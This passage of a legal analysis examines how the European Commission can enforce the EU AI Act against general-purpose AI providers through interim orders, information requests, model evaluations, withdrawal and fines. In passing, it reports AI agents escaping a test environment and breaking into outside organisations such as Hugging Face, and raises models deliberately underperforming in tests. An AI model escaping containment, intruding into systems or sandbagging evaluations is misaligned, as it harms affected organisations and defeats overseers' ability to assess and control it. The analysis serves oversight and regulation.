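| Prepare technical documentation and, for companies outside the EU, appoint a representative | Not really, because both fall due by release |

Although a missed notification is the easiest breach to prove, it is the weakest reason to stop a launch. Article 5(3) does not expressly require the infringement to cause the danger, so a late notification for a dangerous model might technically be enough to block it. A court would probably ask whether blocking the model was proportionate to the breach.

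Poor assessment of development risks would be a much better reason for the Commission to act before release, but the company holds the evidence. Other duties, such as documentation, fall due at release, so a company that is obviously about to launch without it has not yet infringed anything. Article 5(3) requires a finding of an infringement and does not mention imminent ones.

The Commission seems to think that the duty to report incidents already applies during testing. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI's failure to submit a report, required by the Act, about its models getting out of a test environment in May 2026.

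### Whether the Act allows such an order

An implementing regulation cannot give the Commission powers that the law it implements does not. This one cites two provisions of the Act as its basis, and neither mentions interim measures. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out the arrangements for model evaluations and for choosing experts. Article 101(6) requires "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine.

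The regulation does little to fill the gap. Its recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, cover access to models, the right to be heard and time limits for fines, but not interim measures. Its first article limits its subject to evaluations and to proceedings that may lead to fines, whereas Article 5(3) concerns orders given before any such proceedings begin. Legislators wrote a similar power into the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but not into the AI Act.

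CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, made this objection when the regulation was still a draft. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argued that EU law provides for such measures only against AI systems, and that the Commission should delete Article 5(3). If the article stayed, CCIA Europe wanted it to give the provider a right to be heard first and to require proof of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept Article 5(3) and added neither safeguard, though it accepted some other criticism of the draft. For example, it raised the minimum time for a company's written response to preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

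The complaint that providers get no hearing is only partly right, because a recital printed with Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Article 18 normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, but lifts that requirement when a case is urgent because of "health or safety requirements" or other public interests. Article 5(3) uses nearly the same words, which would explain its strange reference to damage to "safety requirements". Providers could therefore often lose their right to be heard in the situations for which Article 5(3) exists.

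CCIA Europe also warned that an order could disrupt the many products built on a model and might be unworkable for open-source models. These problems are serious after release, but they are reasons to act before it, when nobody depends on the model or has copied its weights. An order to keep an open model off the market could work only before release.

The Commission's best defence is probably Article 93, which already allows it to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Article 5(3) could be read as a rule about using that power quickly. The recital on enforcement helps the Commission a little, because under it the duties should be enforceable "inter alia" through requested measures, so the list may not be complete. But Article 93 provides for requests and Article 5(3) for orders, and a recital cannot create a power. On the wording alone, CCIA Europe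 has the stronger argument about the legal basis. Until the EU's courts decide, a provider that receives an order would have good reason to challenge it, and the Commission would have good reason to rely on Article 93 as well.

### The research exemption

Article 2(8) could defeat an order even if the legal basis held. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model from the Act until the model is on the market or in service. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains no express exception for systemic-risk models. If the exclusion means what it appears to mean, a provider cannot breach the Act while it is still testing a model, so the Commission would have no infringement to find.

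Whether the Act applies before release became a practical dispute in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

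Other parts of the Act support Scannell's reading. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 25, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the exemption to "product-oriented" work, so it is not limited to universities. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, centered on when something goes on the market or into service.

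The Commission reads the Act differently. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks from a model's development, and so does Article 52, under which a provider may have to notify the Commission before a model meets the threshold. Recital 97 says that systemic-risk models "should always be subject" to their duties, but its next sentence excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, so it can support either reading.

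A defender of the exemption can reconcile it with Article 55 by arguing that the provider owes nothing during development but must be able to show, once it releases the model, that it dealt with the development risks. A poor assessment would then become an infringement on the day of release. Recital 25 fits this reading because it preserves the duties that apply once a product is on the market.

The same explanation does not work for the notification duty, because such an early deadline would make no sense if the duty only took effect at release. The exemption therefore cannot be as complete as Scannell suggests. It is less clear whether the duty to assess development risks also falls outside the exemption, but the Commission's reading seems better, mainly because Article 55 mentions development separately from release and use.

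Another way around the exemption depends less on broad questions of interpretation. The Commission counts all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a new version of a model that customers already use is no longer "prior to" being on the market, and the exemption should not apply. This would cover many product updates, but not models from new pre-training runs, where the largest jumps in ability are likely.

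The exemption may not cover models that a company uses internally before release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads it as covering activities before any deployment, such as pre-training and later rounds of training. On that reading, the exemption would no longer apply once a company's own staff start using an unreleased model, though Apollo Research says that some uncertainty remains for general-purpose models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The question matters in practice because OpenAI found that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

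In practice the Commission claims less power than its own reading would allow. According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce in the testing phase unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Act contains no rule about escapes, and Scannell called it a stretch to say that an agent goes into service by breaking out of its test environment. The official's position also leaves out a model that has not escaped but is about to be released with a bad risk assessment, which is the case where Article 5(3) would be most useful.

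### Claude Mythos in spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, four months before the Commission's powers took effect. According to Farrell, it was the company's largest and most capable model up to then. It had found thousands of vulnerabilities in software that the internet depends on, and it was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had built the simulation. Anthropic did not release Mythos publicly, but gave access to selected US companies that run critical technology so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them.

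The British institute published its own test results within six days of the announcement. It had no legal power over Anthropic and relied entirely on the company's goodwill. The EU had a law but could not enforce it until August. Before then, the Commission could only ask for answers or access, and Anthropic could decline without risking a fine.

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic did offer ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, voluntary access. ENISA advises the Commission on cybersecurity, but the AI Office supervises providers under the Act, and access for ENISA does not amount to a model evaluation by the AI Office. When a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen replied that information requests and, where necessary,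 access to models would become mandatory in August.

In July, when it still lacked those powers, the Commission announced that it would work with ENISA on a "blueprint" for access to advanced AI for cybersecurity. The blueprint is guidance for European organisations that want access and does not oblige companies to grant it. The Commission also plans a new EU capacity for evaluating models, which it expects to be running in 2027.

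| What the Commission might want | April to July 2026 | Since August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designate a model that the provider has not notified | Possible | Possible |
| Answers to questions | Only if Anthropic agreed | It can fine a provider that refuses, though a company could contest questions about an unreleased model |
| Access for testing | Only if Anthropic agreed | It can demand access to a model on the EU market; an unreleased model is disputed |
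| Restriction or withdrawal of a released model | No power | It can request this and fine a provider that does not comply |
| A halt to a planned release | No power | Possibly, under Article 5(3) |

Even the right-hand column applies only if the Act covers a model like Mythos, which is uncertain when the release is restricted. Farrell argues that if a company plans to put a model on the EU market, the Act applies from pre-training onward. Coverage would then depend largely on the company's plans, and a company can say that it has none for Europe. Supplying the model to European users could count as placing it on the market, but letting ENISA examine it might not, if a court did not regard that as commercial activity.

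An order under Article 5(3) would have been of little use against Mythos, because Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back. The EU lacked a way to inspect it. A power to block release matters more when a company wants to release its model. Within days, Farrell pointed to OpenAI, which had announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with similar abilities, and planned to release it with far fewer restrictions.

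## Asking for documents and testing the model

Doubts about the Commission's power over unreleased models matter much less once a model is on the EU market, because the Commission can then demand documents and answers under Article 91 and test the model under Article 92. It has no duty to examine every model, so most investigations will begin when something makes the AI Office suspicious.

### How a concern reaches the AI Office

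Model Reports are the AI Office's routine source of information. Companies submit them whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and the Office can compare how several companies treat the same risk. But each company writes its report to explain why it released a model. A careful reader can find a weak argument or a missing test, though rarely a danger that the company overlooked.

#### Incident reports

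Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't set a deadline in days. The Code of Practice specifies the number of days, which depends on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | 2 days |
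| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights elsewhere | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period begins when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The first report describes what happened, who was harmed and how the company has responded. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

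A company has ten days to report a death but only two to report a power failure. The Act orders the deadlines the same way for high-risk AI systems. The shorter deadline for power failures makes sense if the aim is to stop a failure that may still be spreading.

The Act's own definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it needs to report a breach only if the breach led to one of the harms that the definition does list.

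The company is also the first to decide whether its model was involved, so a lack of reports may mean that there were no incidents or that nobody checked for them. In 2026, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to a story linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but the Commission has acknowledged that the company failed to report its models' escape from a test environment in May. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that "we learned of" the Hugging Face break-in "from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true, because incident reports go to the AI Office and not to Parliament.

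#### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, mainly on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under Article 90, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

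The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. It can ask the panel for more information first, and the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete. If the AI Office decides to use its powers, three panel members advise on the case.

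The rules make it hard for the panel to issue an alert, although one from 31 specialists would be difficult to ignore. The panel cannot demand documents from a company. A member working on a panel task can ask the AI Office to request them, but only with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, and the AI Office can refuse. If the documents arrive, only that member and the other contributors to the task may see them, normally three people in all. An alert based on confidential documents would therefore need votes from many members who had not seen them.

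Another obstacle is that the Commission pays panel members only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Alerts the panel issues on its own initiative are therefore unpaid work, and most members have full-time jobs at universities.

The panel can raise a subject without an alert. According to the European Commission's page on the panel's work, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

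#### Complaints, employees and the press

A downstream provider, a company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system, can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. Under *Article 89*, the complaint must give the model provider's contact point, the facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspecting an infringement. Downstream providers use the model every day and may be the first to notice that an update has changed how it behaves. But their products depend on the model provider's goodwill, and they know little about how it trained or tested the model.

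The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a general complaint tool, as Mätzler reports. Employees are the most likely source of a test result that a company has left out of its Model Report, because hardly anyone else could know about it. The whistleblower tool is confidential, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). Confidentiality helps less when only a few people saw the result, since the company can guess who reported it. Many of these employees also work outside the EU, where EU law gives them little protection against dismissal.

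Press reports are quick and cost the AI Office nothing. They rarely prove an infringement, but the Office can learn from them exactly what to ask for.

### Asking for documents

The optional structured dialogue before a formal request is useful when nobody yet understands a problem well, because specialists on both sides can work out which documents exist and which questions make sense. The Act sets no end date for a dialogue, so a company can delay for weeks by giving polite but vague answers. If several meetings have produced neither documents nor delivery dates, the dialogue has failed. The Commission can send a formal request at any time.

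Under Article 91, which the European Commission publishes with the rest of the amended Act, the request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose
- the information required
- the period for answering
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

The Commission will learn more if it asks for specific records. If it asks a company to "describe your testing for biological risk", the company can answer in general terms. It could instead ask for every result from tests of biological capability between two dates, including unfinished runs, with the version of the model used in each. But it can only be that precise if it already knows roughly what the company did.

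The Commission sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request as long as it does not mislead the Commission. Article 91 of the AI Act does not allow this, because the provider "shall supply" the information. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that refusing a request is "finable on its own". The Commission does not also have to prove that the model is unsafe.

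#### Time limits and extensions

The European Commission sets the deadline for an answer case by case, as the Act does not fix a number of days. Its implementing regulation of July 2026 requires it to weigh the company's right to be heard against the need to proceed with the investigation. A company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay would harm the case.

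Several practical rules matter to whoever has to answer:

- Time starts on the next working day, so the period for a request that arrives on a Friday normally starts on Monday.
- The company must send its answer digitally, with a qualified electronic signature (the type to which EU law gives the same effect as a handwritten one).
- An answer counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement.
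- A file that the Commission cannot open, that contains a virus or whose signature it cannot verify does not count as received, though the company gets a chance to fix the problem.
- Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for errors and omissions.

#### What a request can achieve

Requesting information is the easiest formal power for the Commission to use. It can request information about any general-purpose model without first consulting the member states. The answers also create a record, which is useful if a company later gives a different account.

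Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in Lawfare before the powers took effect that the AI Office should send routine requests to all the Code's signatories rather than wait for a specific failure. He argued that this would show where companies fall short before bad habits become accepted practice. By Mätzler's account, the August requests were closer to the routine kind. They covered basics such as classification, documentation and whether the company had appointed a representative, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Routine requests also avoid marking the companies that receive them as suspects. Their drawback is the work of reading all the answers.

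An incomplete answer can be easy to miss. A company may describe its policy when the question was about results, give averages that hide one alarming test result, or send thousands of pages with the important one in the middle. The AI Office can check the answers against the Model Report, the company's public statements and its competitors' answers. It can also check them against what employees have told it, though quoting an employee too exactly in a follow-up question could identify them.

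A complete answer can also leave out what matters most. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety depends not only on findings but also on decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without prescribing them. Article 91 probably already allows the Commission to ask who decided to stop testing, when and why, because it covers any information necessary for assessing compliance. A taxonomy would still help the AI Office identify which decisions to ask about and compare the answers.

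McNeil reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviews, so a company could reasonably ask for the questions in writing.

### When the Commission may test a model

Documents mostly contain what the company found, so the AI Office has to test the model itself, or have someone else do it, to discover what the company missed. Article 92, as published by the European Commission, allows this on two grounds.

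One ground for evaluating a model is to assess whether its provider complies with the Act when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This applies to any general-purpose model, but the Commission must first ask for information and be able to explain what is still missing. A provider can delay the evaluation by repeatedly sending a little more information.

The other ground is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It covers only systemic-risk models, but it is the better ground in an urgent case because it requires neither an earlier information request nor a suspected infringement. Christoph describes an alert from the Scientific Panel as the trigger, but Article 92 refers to investigations "in particular following" an alert, so the AI Office can act without one.

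Before evaluating a model on either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. Governments may know of related incidents, and their support would be valuable if a large American company resisted. The Board cannot veto an evaluation, but consulting it could cause delay, because Article 92 sets no time limit and makes no exception for emergencies. The AI Office should agree on a fast written procedure with the Board before it needs one.

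The Commission then asks for access in a decision that must give the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and possible fines. The implementing regulation also requires the decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision may set minimum requirements for speed and capacity.

Those requirements matter because a company can grant access to a model but still limit how quickly testers can use it. Suppose the testers want an AI agent to attempt 500 tasks ten times each, and each attempt takes two hours, for a total of 10,000 hours of running time. The tests take about four days if the company allows 100 sessions at once, but twelve weeks if it allows only five.

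### How deep the access can go

The shallowest form of access is an application programming interface (API), through which a program sends the model prompts and receives its answers. Testing through an API alone is called "black-box" testing, because the tester sees only the prompts and answers. The regulation allows much deeper access. It lists the types of access without explaining them, but in practice they would allow roughly the following.

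| Access | What testers can do | What they may still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API | Test the model much as a customer would | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Internal access | Test versions that customers cannot use, such as one with fewer safeguards | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Source code | Check how the company trains, filters and monitors the model | Most of the model's behaviour, which depends on its weights |
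| Weights | Run the model themselves, train it not to refuse and study its internal workings | The filters and tools around the model in the real service |
| Hosting infrastructure and the state of the running system | Check what customers actually receive, or pause the model during a task and change something | Earlier versions and decisions made in training |

The Commission can ask for everything that the provider's own employees can access, but the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission therefore cannot demand the weights just to check whether a chatbot answers a dangerous question, because an API is enough for that. A model's answers may not show whether it deliberately performs badly in tests. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that evaluators need to study a model's internals to uncover hidden risks.

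Deeper access creates security problems. Copying the weights to another set of computers gives thieves a second target. The testers can instead leave the weights where they are and work on the company's machines, but then the company can watch what the testers do. If it learns the test questions, it could train the model to answer them correctly.

The regulation lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that could record the Commission's access, but only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This weakens the provider's security, because those logs would help it notice an intruder or a dishonest tester. A sensible compromise would be to log who connects and how much data leaves the system, but not the prompts or answers.

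Providers must also remove technical and other constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation. A company that wanted to resist without openly refusing could leave a filter on, limit the number of requests or supply a version with weaker tools. Testers might then conclude that the model was less capable than it is. Testers can check for this by repeating a few tests that the company has already published results for. If the model does much worse for the Commission than for the company, there is probably something wrong with the access, or the published results overstated its abilities.

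### Who does the testing

The Commission can use its own staff, members of the Scientific Panel or outside experts under contract.

Staff have no clients in the industry, and what they learn from one company's model helps them test the next. But there are few staff (figures below).

The Commission can appoint panel members without a public call, so they are the quickest source of outside help. They serve in a personal capacity and cannot delegate their responsibilities, so they are better suited to judging a company's methods or designing a test than to running thousands of agent sessions, which takes a team of engineers. A panel member who joins an evaluation may have to give up other panel work if the two conflict.

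Outside organisations can bring such a team and their own testing software. The Commission normally has to publish a call for expressions of interest or run a procurement procedure before it appoints them. It can also use one call to create a standing list, then appoint organisations from it without another selection. Having that list in place before an emergency avoids most of this delay.

#### The independence test

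Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider:

- whether the expert shares owners, governance, managers, staff or resources with a provider
- any contracts the expert has had with AI companies, including the one under evaluation, in the past 12 months or longer
- earlier appointments by the Commission to carry out evaluations

These are factors to weigh, so a recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert. The expert must remain independent throughout the appointment, declare any interests and keep the provider's information secure.

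A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if the expert's circumstances change or if security lapses. The regulation does not require testing to stop while the Commission considers an objection.

People usually learn to test the most advanced models by working with the companies that make them, and the Code adds to these ties by requiring signatories to hire outside evaluators for many releases. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the Scientific Panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI before release. Such work makes someone more useful to the Commission but also gives it a reason to examine their independence. Disqualifying everyone who had a contract with a provider in the past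 year would exclude many of the best testers, while ignoring those contracts would let a company buy goodwill from people who might later investigate it. Excluding only those who recently worked for the provider under investigation seems a reasonable compromise, though someone paid by a competitor might have a motive to be harsh.

The AI Office is also working out how to judge the evaluators that companies hire themselves. In July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring these evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants wanted clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Commission could use similar scores when it chooses its own experts.

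#### When the test no longer matches the model

By the time testers finish evaluating a model, the company may have trained it further, changed its instructions or connected it to new tools. The results may then overstate or understate the current version's risks. Because the Commission counts all versions from one pre-training run as the same model, its legal case can continue after an update, but the evidence may no longer describe the version customers are using.

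The Commission can reduce this problem by using the access decision to name the model version, require the company to keep it available and ask for notice of changes. It can then repeat the few most important tests on the current version before it acts. The implementing regulation also provides for real-time or near real-time information through APIs, which could help the AI Office notice when a model has changed.

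A more ambitious approach is to have evaluators work inside the company for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on such "embedded evaluations". The evaluators would have the same kind of access as an employee to internal models, systems, staff and documents. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. An embedded evaluator would know about a new version before outsiders did, and could hear about a test that the company decided not to run. But after a year of working alongside the company's staff, the evaluator might start to adopt their views. The Commission's list of topics includes rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods.

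The Commission could probably order employee-level access for a particular evaluation under Article 92. A permanent presence would be harder to justify, because the request must state a purpose and the evaluation must serve it.

### How many people do this work

Published figures for the AI Office's capacity appear to conflict, mostly because they count different groups.

| Figure | Who it counts | Date and source |
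| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | Staff in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models | 28 July 2026, The Next Web |
| More than 40 | Staff in the AI safety unit | Between April and July 2026, Commission reply reported by Pisonero Hernández |
| More than 140 | All AI Office staff, including the safety unit | The same reply |
| 38 | "Additional" people who will monitor AI companies | 31 July 2026, McNeil |
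| 60 | Members of the Scientific Panel, who are not AI Office staff | Appointed 1 June 2026, European Commission |
| At least 160 | Recommended staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | Pour Demain, as reported by Lawfare in May 2026 |

The figures of 36 and "more than 40" almost certainly refer to the same unit. People may have left between the two counts, or one count may include support staff or vacant posts. According to a reply reported by Pisonero Hernández, most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

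McNeil's figure of 38 probably describes the same unit as the other two figures, at the time it took up its new powers, because it is so close to them and appeared so soon after. If it instead counts new posts added to the existing unit, the total would be between 70 and 80. About 40 is the safer estimate for the summer of 2026.

The safety unit has 36 staff, while the Code's safety experts wanted 100 in that unit alone. This comparison is fairer than one with Pour Demain's figure of 160, which is for all supervision of general-purpose models. That work includes copyright and documentation duties, so people outside the safety unit may do some of it. The AI Office's total of 140 staff is not a good match for the 160 either, because many of them do other work.

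Suppose ten companies have systemic-risk models and each must assess four main risks. That makes 40 combinations of company and risk. A unit of 40 people could assign one person to each, but it would have nobody left to manage the unit, handle incident reports, answer the companies' lawyers or cover for staff on holiday.

Five members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity" of its tasks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that similar criticism had continued after enforcement began.

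### Staff, access or expertise

Before August 2026, the biggest obstacle to testing was getting access to the models. The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some of the most advanced models, and Anthropic agreed to share Mythos only in June, after months of requests. The law has now largely solved this problem for models on the EU market, because the Commission can demand employee-level access and fine a company that refuses.

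Staff numbers limit how many companies the AI Office can supervise at once. They matter most for information requests, which mostly involve reading, comparing and writing back. More money would help fairly quickly, since a capable lawyer or policy analyst can learn to check a safety framework within months.

Extra funding takes longer to improve model evaluations. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said in October 2026 that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing takes highly qualified specialists, experience and enough time, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). Christoph considers qualified independent evaluators even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. The independence test reduces their number further, and AI companies compete to hire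 the same people.

Expertise is therefore probably the main limit on testing models already on the market. A large team of inexperienced testers with full access to the weights could still miss a dangerous ability, and the company could then cite their result as evidence that its model was safe. A few skilled testers can learn a lot through an ordinary API. They can also tell when a company's answer is evasive, which makes information requests more effective. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos without legal power to demand access, which suggests that companies give access more readily to testers who can tell them something useful.

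The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and the Scientific Panel gives it specialists it could not easily hire. Neither replaces a permanent team that has tested several generations of models. For unreleased models, access still limits testing more than expertise does, because a company may be legally able to withhold the model from even an excellent team.

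## Ordering changes, withdrawal and fines

When documents or tests reveal a problem, the Commission can have the model changed or taken off the market under Article 93, and can fine the company under Article 101. The two powers are independent. The Commission can request a change without opening a case for a fine, and it can fine a company for a problem the company has already fixed.

### What Article 93 allows

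The Commission may request measures "where necessary and appropriate". The European Commission's current text of the article, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists these:

| What the Commission can request | Extra condition | Models it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None | All general-purpose AI models |
| Measures to mitigate a risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level | In practice, systemic-risk models |
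| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | All general-purpose AI models |

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 93. The Future of Life Institute notes that the article doesn't expressly oblige providers to comply, and traces the obligation to their general duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3).

Under Article 93, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can request better safeguards, but the article doesn't require an evaluation, or even an infringement, before a withdrawal, which is the most drastic measure. In practice the Commission would still need strong evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a court would ask why a milder one would not have worked. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described restriction, withdrawal and recall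 as measures for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That limit is the Commission's policy and does not appear in Article 93.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, or disabling it. For models, withdrawal would stop new customers from getting the model, and recall would also cut off existing ones. A careful request would make clear whether existing customers must also lose access, because otherwise a provider could close new sign-ups and argue that it had complied.

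### The missing Article 55

The compliance measure covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the additional duties for systemic-risk models. Article 53 deals with documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright and cooperation with the authorities. Article 54 requires companies from outside the EU to appoint a representative. The Commission can therefore use the measure to request that a provider complete its documentation, but not that it redo a poor risk assessment, report an incident or protect the model's weights properly. The measure also does not cover the duty in Article 52 to notify the Commission.

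Summaries of the Act often leave this out. The Future of Life Institute and Lawfare, for example, both describe the measure as covering a provider's obligations in general.

The omission may be deliberate. Legislators may have wanted the compliance measure to cover paperwork and the mitigation measure to cover dangerous models, with an evaluation required before mitigation because mitigation can be expensive and intrusive. But this does not explain why incident reporting and cybersecurity were omitted, since a breach of those duties can be obvious without testing the model. If the omission was a drafting error, legislators did not correct it when they amended the Act in 2026.

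The recital on enforcement, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, supports a broader power because it refers to "the obligations" without excluding any, but it cannot override an article this clear.

The Commission has several ways around the gap:

- It can evaluate the model and then request mitigation. This suits a poor risk assessment, because the tests may show what the company missed.
- It can request that the provider restrict the model until it has finished the missing work. A court might accept this for a serious security flaw but probably not for a late incident report.
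- It can accept a binding commitment from the provider, if the provider offers one.
- It can send an information request for the facts that an incident report should have contained.
- It can fine the provider, because Article 101 covers infringements of all "relevant provisions" of the Act.

It could also rely on the duty to cooperate, which the compliance measure covers because the duty is in Article 53. That argument might work if a company refused to hand over a report. It is a much weaker basis for making a company rewrite its risk assessment, because almost any duty could then count as "cooperation".

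A fine does not completely fill the gap, because Article 101 does not let the Commission order a company to end an infringement. A company could pay the fine and continue the infringement. The Commission could then fine it again, but that would require another case.

### Binding commitments

A company under investigation may prefer to propose its own remedy during a structured dialogue. If the Commission makes the proposed remedy a binding commitment, it can also declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by changing their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

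Only providers of systemic-risk models can use the commitment procedure, and only to reduce a systemic risk, so it does not cover disputes about copyright or documentation. When a commitment works, the company avoids a formal finding against it and can design a remedy that fits its own systems, while the Commission gets a change without having to prove an infringement. The Commission can also get measures it could not easily have requested, including better security for the model's weights.

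The Commission risks closing a case in return for a vague promise, such as "We will strengthen our safeguards against cyber misuse", which would be almost impossible to enforce. A useful commitment might require the company, by a fixed date, to block at least 99% of requests of a particular type in a test set held by the AI Office, on every version of the model available in the EU. It should also cover later versions, or the company could satisfy it by replacing the model.

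It is unclear whether the Commission can fine a company solely for breaking a commitment. Article 101 covers failure to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, but a commitment is something the company offers and the Commission accepts. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, expressly allows fines for breaking commitments. Under the AI Act, the safer course for the Commission is to pursue the original infringement, or to formally request the same measure and fine the company if it refuses.

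#### Reopening a case

The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 allows it to reopen proceedings that it has closed, including when:

- the measures have not worked
- the company has broken its commitments
- the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly

The last ground matters because a model can become more dangerous after a case closes, for example when the company connects it to new tools. The word "including" means that the list is not complete. CCIA Europe objected that under the draft a case might never really end, and wanted the Commission to reopen one only for significant new evidence. A company does need to know when a case is over, but a rule limited to evidence about the original case would not cover a later change in the model.

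These rules apply to proceedings for a fine. If the Commission accepts commitments before opening such proceedings, it has none to reopen. It would have to start a case even though it had declared that there were no further grounds for action. It can protect itself by stating in the decision which events would end the effect of that declaration.

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of that amount.

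The same maximum covers all four grounds for a fine:

- infringing the Act's relevant provisions
- failing to answer an information request, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to comply with a measure under Article 93
- failing to give access for an evaluation

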